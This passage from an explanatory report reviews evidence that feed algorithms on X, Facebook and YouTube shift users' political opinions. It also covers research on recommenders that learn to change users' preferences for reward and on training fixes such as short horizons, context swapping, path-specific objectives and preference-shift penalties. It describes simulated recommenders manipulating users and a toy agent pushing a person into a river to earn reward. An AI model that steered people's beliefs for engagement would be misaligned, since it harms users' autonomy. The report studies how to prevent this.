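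These feeds are the nearest thing in the field to an opinion target. Stray and colleagues chose which attitudes they wanted to change, particularly hostility, and rearranged what people read to change them. Participants consented, and the researchers discuss the ethics openly. Up to six months of this moved people's feelings by a point or two. Unlike Chollet's loop, however, the feeds did not measure each person's attitudes and adjust to the response, so we can infer little from the result about how much such feedback would add.

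The re-ranking studies changed affective polarisation, while switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not. This is probably because the studies targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas the switch also changed how much entertainment, news and other content users saw. X's engagement ranking may still affect hostility in the short run. When Milli and others asked users about individual tweets, users reported feeling more favourable to their own political group and less favourable to the other after reading tweets from the engagement-based feed than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. These reactions may or may not accumulate over time.

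### YouTube, and posts that provoke replies

Many studies of YouTube examine what it recommends, so they cannot show what viewers come to believe. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one by Ribeiro and others, who analysed 330,000 videos from 349 political channels and found that recommendations led from milder to more extreme content. Brown and others asked 527 real users to follow recommendations according to random rules. They found minimal evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their views, but the recommendations leaned somewhat towards moderately conservative videos.

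A 2025 experiment by Liu and others found, according to its title, "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure to slanted recommendations. Stray and colleagues group it with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a brief run of one-sided videos reliably radicalises people, but it can't rule out slower effects on viewers who return every day.

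*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) also concerns what the feed shows. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

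This happens mostly because people reply to posts that anger them, and X's ranking gives replies a lot of weight. Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X* reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, and that Democrats in particular used them to confront posts they disagreed with. The researchers do not know why the parties differed. They collected their data in September and October 2024, and X has since changed its ranking. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that giving extra weight to likely replies to friends' posts had greatly reduced such content.

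A feed full of opponents' posts looks like the middle phase of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, but that recommender gave up immediate clicks to show them. X ranks a provocative post highly because users are likely to reply to it right away, so a ranker that considered only immediate engagement would choose it. The study of X was also observational and did not measure changes in users' values, so it can't show whether the provocation altered anyone's opinions.

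The table brings the results together. Positive figures for X's algorithm mean a more conservative position.

| Study | Design | Sample | Effect on attitudes | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Random switch on X, 7 weeks, 2023 | 1,206 | +0.12 standard deviations | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | Same | 3,759 | +0.02 standard deviations | About −0.03 to 0.06 |
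| Guess and others | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, up to 3 months, 2020 | US users who consented | None detected | Covers removal of the algorithm only |
| Nyhan and others | Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook, 3 months, 2020 | 23,377 | None detected | Covers removal of content only |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Re-ranking on X, 7 days, 2024 | 727 | Opponents rated 2.11 points warmer | 0.15 to 4.06 |
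| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | Same | 529 | Opponents rated 2.48 points colder | 0.17 to 4.79 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five re-rankings on three platforms, up to 6 months, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller | Index significant at the 5% level |
| Brown and others | Random rules for following YouTube recommendations | 527 | Measured recommendations only | No estimate for attitudes |
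| Liu and others | Short exposure to slanted YouTube recommendations | Laboratory participants | Limited | Short-term only |
| Epstein and colleagues | Comparison of two feeds on X, 2024 | 715 | Measured feed content only | Observational |

### Seven weeks and several years

The experiment gives a reason to doubt that the priority of Republican issues would keep rising by 4.7 points every seven weeks, which would add up to 35 points in a year. People who had already been using the algorithmic feed, many presumably for far longer than seven weeks, stood at 43.3%, less than a point above those who had just switched to it. We would expect this if opinions move quickly at first and then level off, as in the weighted-average model with a fixed anchor.

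The comparison is rough because users chose their original feeds. X's new owner had also taken over less than a year earlier, so even long-standing users of the algorithmic feed may have had only months of exposure to any changes he made. A slow drift in opinion that continues for years could be too small to notice in this comparison.

Comparisons with national trends can mislead in a similar way. Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with about three years of growth in affective polarisation in the United States, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs with about two and a half. These comparisons convey the size of the shift, but the national trend has lasted for decades. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment and do not know how long the effect persisted. In their study, changes in anger and sadness appeared in the feed but were not detectable afterwards.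 Stray and colleagues argue that their effects are sustainable, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months and a platform can leave a ranking in place.

Twitter once had the means to test whether its algorithmic feed changed people's opinions over years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running experiment in which the company kept a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. The published analysis covers political amplification, and found that the algorithm favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Regular surveys of the chronological-feed group and of other users would have shown whether their opinions drifted apart.

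The finding is also relevant to why X's feed leaned right in 2023. The feed already leaned right before Elon Musk bought the company, so optimizing for engagement could have produced the lean without anyone intending it. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that X designed the feed to change users' opinions, although an owner's preferences may have added to the lean.

Observational studies cover longer periods but can't isolate the effect of the ranking. Theo Serlin, a political economist at King's College London, told Straight Arrow News (*Social media like X changes your politics*) that people who used Twitter before Musk's takeover later became more conservative relative to people who did not. A change in who uses the site can't alone explain the result, because the comparison follows the same people. But moderation, the mood of the site and the people posting on it also changed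 in those years, and Serlin says he and his colleagues did not examine the algorithm specifically.

### Who moved

The shift on X appears to have come from Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, a bigger increase than Republicans and Independents saw (52.4% to 54.2%). More exposure therefore does not always mean more persuasion. People seem to have changed their views when the posts fitted what they were already inclined to think. The change in views of the Trump investigations was also concentrated in the statements that fewest people agreed with, which suggests that his more loyal supporters hardened their position.

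Democrats on X saw more conservative posts but showed no clear sign of the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulations. However, the increase in exposure was small, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for firm comparisons between parties. If Democrats' views didn't change at all, the average effect of 0.12 standard deviations would imply an effect of about 0.23 for everyone else.

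The average change can be small even when a few people change much more. The experiments have too few participants to detect a susceptible 2% like the one in the chatbot study by Williams and colleagues. If 2% of users moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move, the average change would be 0.02 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of switching X's algorithm off.

All the experiments that changed attitudes took place in the United States, two of them in an election year. Piccardi and colleagues included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and Gauthier and colleagues included only fairly active users. People who rarely use X and see little politics there would probably change less. X's ranking has also changed since these experiments, so even the 2023 estimate may not hold for X today. None of the experiments could measure how creators adapt to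 a ranking that applies to everyone.

Short studies can also miss real changes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports that a week on X's algorithmic or chronological timeline changed the news people saw, but their perceptions of their information environment changed less. People may not notice that their feed has changed, so asking them whether it influences them is a poor substitute for comparing their opinions with those of people who saw a different feed.

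### What no experiment has compared

No published field experiment compares a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one and measures opinions. The teams led by Gauthier and Guess each compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, and those led by Piccardi and Stray applied fixed rules on top of the platforms' rankings. The published versions of X's ranking formula use predictions of immediate responses, so the shift in opinions on X is best read as an example of how a feed can change opinions without planning.

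*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closest to studying a ranking policy in a loop with people. In its second experiment, 1,534 participants chose from ranked lists of ten news items, and the rankings updated as people clicked. Each ranking evolved over about 253 interactions, with a succession of different people making the choices. Each participant stated a stance, clicked on one item and moved on to the next task. The experiment could therefore show how clicks change a ranking, but it couldn't measure how months of recommendations affect one person's opinions.

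The experiments on X show that a feed can change at least some opinions, which a recommender rewarded for engagement would need to be able to do if it were to increase engagement by changing opinions. They do not show that users engage more because their opinions have changed. People who switched to X's algorithm used the site more and became more conservative, but the algorithm also showed them more entertainment and more popular posts, which could explain the extra use on their own. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change people's opinions by some other means and then observe how they used the same feed.

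Sample size is another obstacle. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations takes about 1,100 people in each group. If a long horizon added a tenth of that to the effect of a myopic feed, an experiment would need about 110,000 people in each group to answer a survey about politics. No academic team has recruited that many with a browser extension. Twitter's chronological group would have been large enough even if only one user in ten had replied.

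## Can training be changed so that influencing users does not pay?

A company can change how it trains a recommender to avoid rewarding it for influencing users. It can count fewer later clicks, or stop rewarding the recommender for clicks that its own earlier choices made more likely. It can calculate the reward as if the feed had not affected users' opinions. It can also predict how a new feed would shift users' preferences and penalize large shifts.

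These methods can aim either to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences or to give it an incentive to preserve them, and Krueger and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A system with no incentive to change preferences may still change them incidentally, while one with an incentive to preserve them will work against any change. Krueger and colleagues often prefer the first aim, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

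None of these methods restrains an operator who wants to move users toward a particular opinion, because that operator would leave the reward for doing so in place.

### A shorter horizon

In the thirty-article example, opening with a single right-wing article increased total clicks only at a horizon of five steps or more, so cutting the horizon to four would remove the reason to do it. But the safe length depends on how strongly readers react, which the company may not know. If each right-wing article multiplied Dana's interest in left-wing ones by 1.8 instead of 1.2, opening with one would increase total clicks within two steps. A one-step horizon avoids the problem however strongly she reacts, because no later click counts.

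In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of shortening the horizon. Two are helpful: training can no longer discover influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows, and influence that takes a long time to increase reward becomes less worthwhile. But a short horizon also hides harm that appears late, such as the harm from clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

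Ignoring the future also reduces engagement. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, a recommender trained with γ = 0.99 scored 7.49 on engagement and one trained with γ = 0 scored 5.71, about 24% less. A platform would need a strong reason to accept a loss of that size, although nobody knows whether the gap would be as large with real users.

The company must also make sure that no other process, such as an outer loop or A/B tests that select for long-term results, brings back the longer horizon. Even then, a feed optimized only for the next step can cause users' opinions to drift.

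### Moving learners between audiences

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to keep short-sighted learners short-sighted when an outer loop selects among them. The method trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the next learner placed there.

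In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the outer loop normally copies cooperators, because they score higher than defectors. But if a single cooperator rotates among defectors, it always arrives where someone has just defected, so it scores −1. The defector that follows it scores ½. The outer loop therefore discards the cooperator, which is what the designers want in this test.

Swapping reduced undesirable behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. It worked less well with ten learners and an outer loop that acted after every step. In that setting, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

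The method failed in the simulated news site. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran that simulation and found a likely reason. At first, swapping slowed learning and users' interests drifted less. But it also exposed each recommender to more varied readers, which eventually made it more accurate. Since the simulated readers come to like whatever they see, an accurate recommender that keeps showing each type of reader the same topic causes more drift. Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner eventually returns to places it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

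A news app could copy the scheme by rotating several recommenders among groups of readers. A recommender that annoyed Dana's group today would lose clicks at once, and the one that took over tomorrow would gain from it. However, the method assumes that the recommenders don't affect one another. Readers in different groups talk to each other and read posts by the same creators, so the first recommender could still get some of the benefit.

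### Leaving opinion change out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues start from the premise that it is hard to say which preferences a user ought to have. They call a part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately acting on it can easily harm it, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. They train the system with a path-specific objective instead of rewarding it for good beliefs in users. This objective gives the system no credit for anything it gains through its effect on the user's beliefs.

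The trainer scores an action by estimating how many clicks it would bring if Dana's opinions developed as they would have under some default action. Clicks that the action brings directly still count, but changing her opinions doesn't raise the score, because the calculation uses the opinions she would have had under the default action.

The table applies this to the thirty-article example, with Dana's opinions held where they started.

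| Articles shown | Expected clicks | Clicks that count in training |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing only | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| One right-wing, then left-wing | 10.54 | 8.80 |
| Five right-wing, then left-wing | 19.16 | 8.00 |

The feed that starts by annoying Dana would still get more than twice as many clicks if the app ran it. But it ranks last in training, because the only effect of the right-wing articles that counts there is that she rarely clicks on them.

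Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the default opinions. The simplest is to freeze Dana's opinions at their present value in the calculation. Another is to apply a rule for how such opinions usually drift. The most principled is to simulate how her opinions would develop under a policy the designers trust, such as showing random articles. All three work only if the default opinions do not depend, even indirectly, on the action the trainer is scoring.

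In a small test case, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. Taking the long path earns 1 point because the ice cream has melted, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person. A path-specific score treats the person as still standing there even after a push. This gives the short path no value, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

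A feed would likewise adapt to Dana's new tastes if a family argument turned her against the other party, or if one of the feed's own random experiments annoyed her. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases, since the system doesn't plan the change. But the feed can still benefit from changes that it causes by accident.

### What the causal model must contain

To use this method, a company needs a diagram of what affects what that separates Dana's opinions from everything else. If the engineers protected her opinions but overlooked her moods, training could still reward the app for putting her in a worse mood.

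They also need a way to measure the opinions, which clicks do poorly, and a way to calculate what would have happened under the default. Experiments can show how readers respond after a right-wing article and how similar readers respond after a left-wing one, but not how Dana would respond after the right-wing article if she held the opinion that the left-wing one would have given her. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine these effects. A programmer can compute them directly in a simulator.

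Even if the estimate of Dana's default opinions is wrong, the system gains nothing by changing Dana's actual opinions, as long as the default opinions don't depend on the feed's choices. The error does make the feed worse at choosing articles, which lowers engagement.

This also partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's worry that a frozen model of a user goes out of date. The company can update the starting point before each decision, as long as it never credits the current decision with the change.

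Farquhar and colleagues tried all three defaults on the simulated news site. They protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the site, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. Readers' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, but their loyalty changed about as fast. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

The simulated readers' opinions still drifted, though, and even completely random recommendations changed them. The method can therefore protect people only if their opinions are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm as a side effect. They give the example of a reader who is most interested in the material that would radicalise them. A feed could show it for the immediate clicks alone, and a path-specific objective would not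 prevent this.

They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. The 2023 experiment on X counts somewhat against this, since the algorithmic feed changed political opinions even though X's published ranking contains no reward for changing them.

### Learning how preferences move

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that before releasing a new recommender, a company should predict how it would change people's preferences, then penalise it for shifts that look suspicious.

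A neural network uses ordinary logs of what past feeds offered each user, and what the user chose, to estimate the user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so a formula converts it into a prediction of which item the user will pick. Training then adjusts the network until these predictions match the recorded choices.

To test a new recommender, the company lets it choose a set of items for a simulated user, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process. After many such runs, the company has an estimate of how the recommender would change its users' preferences.

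The formula for choices is an assumption that the researchers have to supply:

P(x) ∝ share of x in the feed × exp(β × value of x)

The value of an item depends on how well it matches the user's preferences, and β measures how consistently the user picks the better match. Suppose a feed contains equal amounts of two kinds of article, which Dana values at 0.8 and 0.3. She picks the kind she prefers 62% of the time with β = 1 and 88% with β = 4.

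The formula doesn't account for someone who clicks because friends are in the photo, as Bob the student did, or who clicks on nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that adding a "no choice" option could fix the second problem. They also tested the network with wrong values of β in the formula, and found that a moderate error did little harm but larger errors made the estimates worse. These errors also made the network worse at predicting choices, so a company could notice them. But different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices, and collecting more logged behaviour would not help distinguish them.

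### Two standards for a safe shift

A penalty needs a baseline to compare the new preferences with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines that they call safe, meaning ones they trust not to be especially harmful.

One is the user's initial preferences. They call this a very crude choice because it treats every change as suspect. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and understand everything available. Nobody can do that, so they use a random feed to approximate having no recommender.

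A random feed isn't neutral, however, because it reflects whatever people have posted. If ranking has already led creators to write about political quarrels, a random feed will contain plenty of them. It could also bore users so much that they change in ways they wouldn't have without the app.

For each item a user picks, the system's reward is the equally weighted sum of the item's value under her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had if the recommendations had been random. A feed that makes users love what they used to dislike scores well on current preferences but loses points on the other two.

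### What the penalty did in simulation

The simulated users' preferences were directions on a circle, starting around 130°. Carroll and colleagues set β to 1 at 80° and to 4 at 270°, so users whose preferences pointed towards 270° chose more predictably and were more rewarding for the recommender to serve. This builds Russell's argument about predictability into the simulation. The users also drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, under a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

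Random recommendations moved users towards 80°. The unpenalised RL recommender moved them strongly the other way, towards the more predictable region, and the myopic recommender did the same less strongly. The table gives the total value of the items users picked, with small rounding differences in the sums.

| Value according to | Myopic | RL | Myopic with penalty | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
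| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender had the highest engagement, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences those users started with. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen this recommender, even though it ranks last by the sum.

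The penalised RL recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so its lead on that measure shows that the training worked but not that users were better off. Plots of how preferences changed are better evidence, and they show that preferences stayed much closer to the two baselines.

The penalised recommender's engagement of 5.28 is about 30% below that of the unpenalised RL recommender and 7.5% below that of the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few platforms would agree. A company could choose a smaller penalty, but that would protect users less.

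The penalty may sometimes go too far. Users of the penalised RL recommender picked items that scored 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. The recommender seems to have kept serving tastes that its users had partly moved away from.

Those figures assume that the company knows exactly how users change. In a more realistic trial, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the learned network instead of the "real" simulated users, then tested them on the "real" ones. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked.

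The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a sum of 8.91 for the unpenalised RL recommender, when the true figure was 6.33. Scored by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, their choices had an estimated value of 2.05 and a true value of −1.09. The network ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one in every case, which is what a company choosing between them needs. But a company that relied on the absolute scores would have thought the RL feed mildly acceptable.

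The logs in this study were also unusually helpful, because they covered 10,000 short histories under varied recommenders and much of the data came from nearly random feeds. A real platform may have few such records, and its users' preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect to see next.

Both research teams tested these methods on simulated users. A platform could check the network's predictions on real people without trying to manipulate anyone. It would train the network on logs from before a change in ranking, then compare the forecasts with what users clicked on afterwards. Accurate forecasts of clicks would not confirm the network's estimates of preferences, so the company would also have to ask users what they prefer.

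### How a starting point becomes a trap

Judging a feed by users' initial preferences prevents the system from raising its score by changing the preferences it is judged by, but it can also hold people where they are. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts. Because his initial preferences favour conspiracy content, the system keeps him a believer. If he returned to his earlier outlook, the system would push him back towards conspiracy theories, ignoring what he now wants.

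They also give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have eventually questioned them. Measuring his preferences again each year might not help, since by then he would ask for more of the same.

Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can even lead a system to change that user. In a case adapted from a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then become a poet and hate it. The best policy according to his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he scores every later step at −10.

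Parfit distinguished desires that depend on their own persistence from desires that don't, a difference that clicks don't record. Dana wants to read about sport tonight only if she still feels like it tonight, so there is good reason for her feed to stop acting on that wish once it has gone. Other wishes are meant to hold even if the person later stops caring, such as a wish to keep a promise. Bob's wish not to become a conspiracy theorist is of this second kind, because it is meant to rule out a future in which he no longer minds.

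### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose preferences they use to score the system's actions. The table shows how each applies to Bob before he believes in any conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him if there are more than two steps | Rewards changing people into easier ones |
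| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks people in |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Cannot aim to improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out almost all action |
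| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, a policy passes if every version of the person that could come about would consider it at least as good as having no system. The designer then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on for one version of the person without being worse for another. Suppose Dana's present and future selves would each give life without the app 10 points. A feed worth 25 to her present self and 8 to her future self fails. A feed worth 14 and 12 passes, and so does one worth 12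 and 11, but the designer should prefer the first because both selves rate it higher.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. In the table, five of the eight would not lead the system to influence Bob, which at first seems to count against this conclusion.

But Diana, whom an AI trainer could nudge off the couch, has the same numbers as Bob. An objective that uses only those numbers must treat the two alike, so it cannot both get Diana off the couch and protect Bob from conspiracy theories. For anyone who thinks that the trainer should act and the conspiracy feed should not, seven of the eight objectives therefore give the wrong answer in one of the two cases. Privileged reward avoids this only because the designer can choose to favour the original Bob and the later Diana, and the mathematics does not determine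 that choice.

Some philosophers would tell the designer to ask what people would want if they were fully informed, impartial and calm. Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories and Diana would get up, which are both attractive answers. But a feed cannot collect data on anyone in that condition, and a designer who tried to work out what an ideally informed Dana would think about the tram might well end up with the designer's own opinion.

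The comparison does not prove that no good objective exists. In the model, people can score what the system does but cannot directly score becoming a different person. Diana may dislike the nudge and still want to be someone who exercises, while Bob does not want to become a believer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a model that recorded such wishes might better capture legitimate influence. Their examples also have only a few possible states and do not show how often a real feed would face such conflicts. Introducing chess to someone who would enjoy it, for example, might satisfy every version of that person.

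Several of the objectives also require knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. For a feed, doing nothing could mean closing the app, showing posts at random or showing them in chronological order. On X, even a chronological feed can include posts from accounts that the algorithm led people to follow, so using it as the baseline would count the algorithm's past effects as natural.

### Changing a mind with a good argument

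Suppose Dana opposes the tram extension, and a careful article about its costs would persuade her to support it. Most people would call this a legitimate change of mind, but the training methods treat the article differently.

A path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalizes the feed for changing her opinion. The feed shows her the article if she is likely to click on it anyway. A penalty based on her initial preferences discourages showing it, because she would afterwards choose articles in favour of the tram, which score low under those preferences. If the baseline is random recommendations, the outcome depends on how easily she would have come across such arguments by chance, so the feed loses points for showing her a careful article when such articles are rare. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they did not want a system that actively kept preferences fixed, and they combined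 measures partly for that reason.

Part of the difficulty is that preference measures record what someone ends up preferring but not how she came to prefer it, which many philosophers consider decisive. On one account, manipulation works by bypassing people's reasoning. On another, it depends on their not noticing what is happening. Under both accounts, a feed that keeps a student awake to sell energy drinks is manipulative, while the article on tram costs is not, because Dana can check its figures and knows that she is reading an argument.

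The two accounts disagree about a feed that shows Dana only accurate articles in favour of the tram. Each article appeals to her reason, but the selection works best if she takes it for a fair sample of what people have written. A campaigner who hands her the same articles does nothing wrong, because she knows which side the campaigner is on. This case is a reason to look at the whole selection and at what Dana knows about it, since a feed could manipulate her without showing her any bad arguments.

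The system's reasons for showing something matter too, but they don't settle the question. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition, a system intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward. When a path-specific objective removes that path, the system no longer intends to change Dana in this sense, but it could still radicalise her by accident. A feed could also show her the article on costs because tram supporters click more. The change in her opinion would then be intentional, but the article would be no less sound.

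Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with the change is a weak test, because the converted Bob would say yes. A better test would be to tell Dana how the feed had chosen her articles and ask whether she still held her new opinion. If the cost figures had persuaded her, she probably would. If she learned that the feed had hidden every article on the other side, she might want to read those before answering. Even this test can fail with Bob, because his new beliefs may include reasons to distrust anyone who explains how he acquired them.

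## What can users, auditors and regulators do?

All of those training methods need a company that is willing to use them. If a company is unwilling, users can try to retrain their feeds or switch them off, auditors can look for signs of steering, and regulators can demand changes and impose fines.

### Chollet's proposals and today's settings

In his 2018 essay, Chollet made four proposals for any widely used feed. Its operator should tell users what the algorithm optimises for and how that affects what they read. Users should be able to set the goal themselves, such as learning about a particular subject. The screen should always show how long they have spent on the feed. They should also be able to set a daily limit, after which the algorithm would try to get them to leave.

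Disclosure would help most when a recommender is rewarded directly for changing opinions. Many readers would object if a company disclosed that its app was rewarded for raising support for a tram line. If a feed was rewarded only for clicks, the company could truthfully say that the feed maximises clicks without warning readers that it had learned to change their opinions.

Even when the user sets the goal, the app still needs a way to measure progress toward it. If the app counted finished lessons as learning, it would score best by offering short, easy ones. But Dana could at least choose a change in herself, such as coming to enjoy chess, instead of having the operator choose for her.

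TikTok's time limits are weaker. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers them easy to dismiss (Manila Bulletin, 2026). Chollet's version would be harder to ignore because the algorithm itself would stop optimizing to keep the user on the platform. It would need testing, though, since the Chinese platform's bedtime reminders increased late-night use.

EU law also entitles TikTok's users to a feed without personalisation. Only 0.2% choose it, according to an EU official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Some users may never find this option, though others surely prefer the personalised feed. GFF (2025), a German civil rights organisation, complained that Meta made its non-algorithmic feed awkward to choose and did not let users make it the default. EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, made a similar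 complaint about access to YouTube's equivalent.

### Retraining a feed alone

A user who keeps the personalised feed can try to teach it what she wants through her clicks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how far ahead she must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, she decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. The algorithm aims to maximise that time.

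Suppose Dana watches a political quarrel video for ten minutes and a city planning video for four, although she values the planning video more. If she opens everything, showing her planning videos doesn't increase her viewing time, which is what the algorithm maximizes. For planning videos to bring in more viewing time, she has to open fewer than 40% of the quarrel videos, and she loses some enjoyment with each one she skips.

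As an example with invented numbers, a quarrel video is worth 2 points to her and a planning video 3, and the feed switches to planning after she refuses five quarrels in a row. She gives up 10 points by refusing, then gains 1 point more per video than she would from quarrels, so she breaks even after 15 videos, counting the five she refused. If she cared only about the next ten, she would do better to watch the quarrels. Shirali proves that such a critical horizon exists. Users who look further ahead can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective.

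A "not interested" button can shorten that horizon considerably. Suppose Dana watches the five quarrels and presses the button after each, and the nuisance of each press loses her half a point. If the feed learns as much from a press as from a refusal, she comes out ahead by the eighth video.

The model assumes that the algorithm interprets users' behaviour correctly and that Dana's interests stay fixed during a session, so it doesn't cover a feed that changes what she wants. If weeks of quarrels made her prefer them, she would no longer have a reason to press the button.

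### Retraining a feed together

Many recommenders predict one person's tastes from those of similar people, so users can influence other people's feeds as well as their own. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of such platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Some campaigners ask people to do this to help creators whose work they believe an algorithm suppresses.

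Fedorova and colleagues modelled a recommender that finds patterns in a table of users and items and keeps only the strongest. Suppose 100 readers all like the same four bestsellers, and nine others all like the same four obscure books. If each like counts as 1, the strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is √(readers × books). That gives 20 for the bestsellers and 6 for the obscure books. A system that drops every pattern weaker than 8 discards the nine readers' pattern and recommends bestsellers to them too.

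The bestseller readers can correct this by rating one of the obscure books highly. Their ratings must be high enough to lift the pattern above the cut-off, but not so high that the system wrongly classifies them as fans of obscure books.

Fedorova and colleagues also tried the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then altered the histories of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, adding a niche book and earlier work by niche authors to each history. Readers who wanted such books then got much better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

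Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a mainstream audience. A platform that depends on engagement may also profit from the protest, because the campaigners click more. The method works equally well for propagandists with enough accounts. Chen and colleagues trained outsiders to exploit a recommender in a similar way, though without a political aim.

### Ranking by stated wishes or by agreement

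Platforms could instead ask users what they want to see. Milli and others tried this in a study of Twitter and found that ranking by stated preferences showed users fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts. They warned that it might also reinforce echo chambers, because people may ask for posts from their own side.

Another approach rewards approval from people who usually disagree, and researchers call it bridging. X already uses it in Community Notes, a feature that attaches users' corrections to misleading posts. The software fits a formula to the ratings that users give each note:

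rating ≈ constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support that comes from shared politics. A note then needs a high helpfulness score, which measures the remaining support.

Suppose four in five raters lean left and the rest lean right. Ninety percent of left-leaning raters and 10% of right-leaning ones approve of the first note, while 60% of both groups approve of the second. The first note would win a simple vote, 74% to 60%. But if the formula gives the two sides viewpoints of −1 and 1, and everything else is equal, the second note wins with a helpfulness of 0.6 to the first note's 0.5.

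A correction is easier to judge than a whole feed. The best field evidence on feeds comes from the challenge run by Stray and colleagues. Only one of its five alternatives resembled bridging, so the small combined effect is a poor measure of bridging alone. Bridging also favours whatever both sides already accept. A minority with a justified complaint against the city might never get approval from people who don't share its experience, so its posts would rank low.

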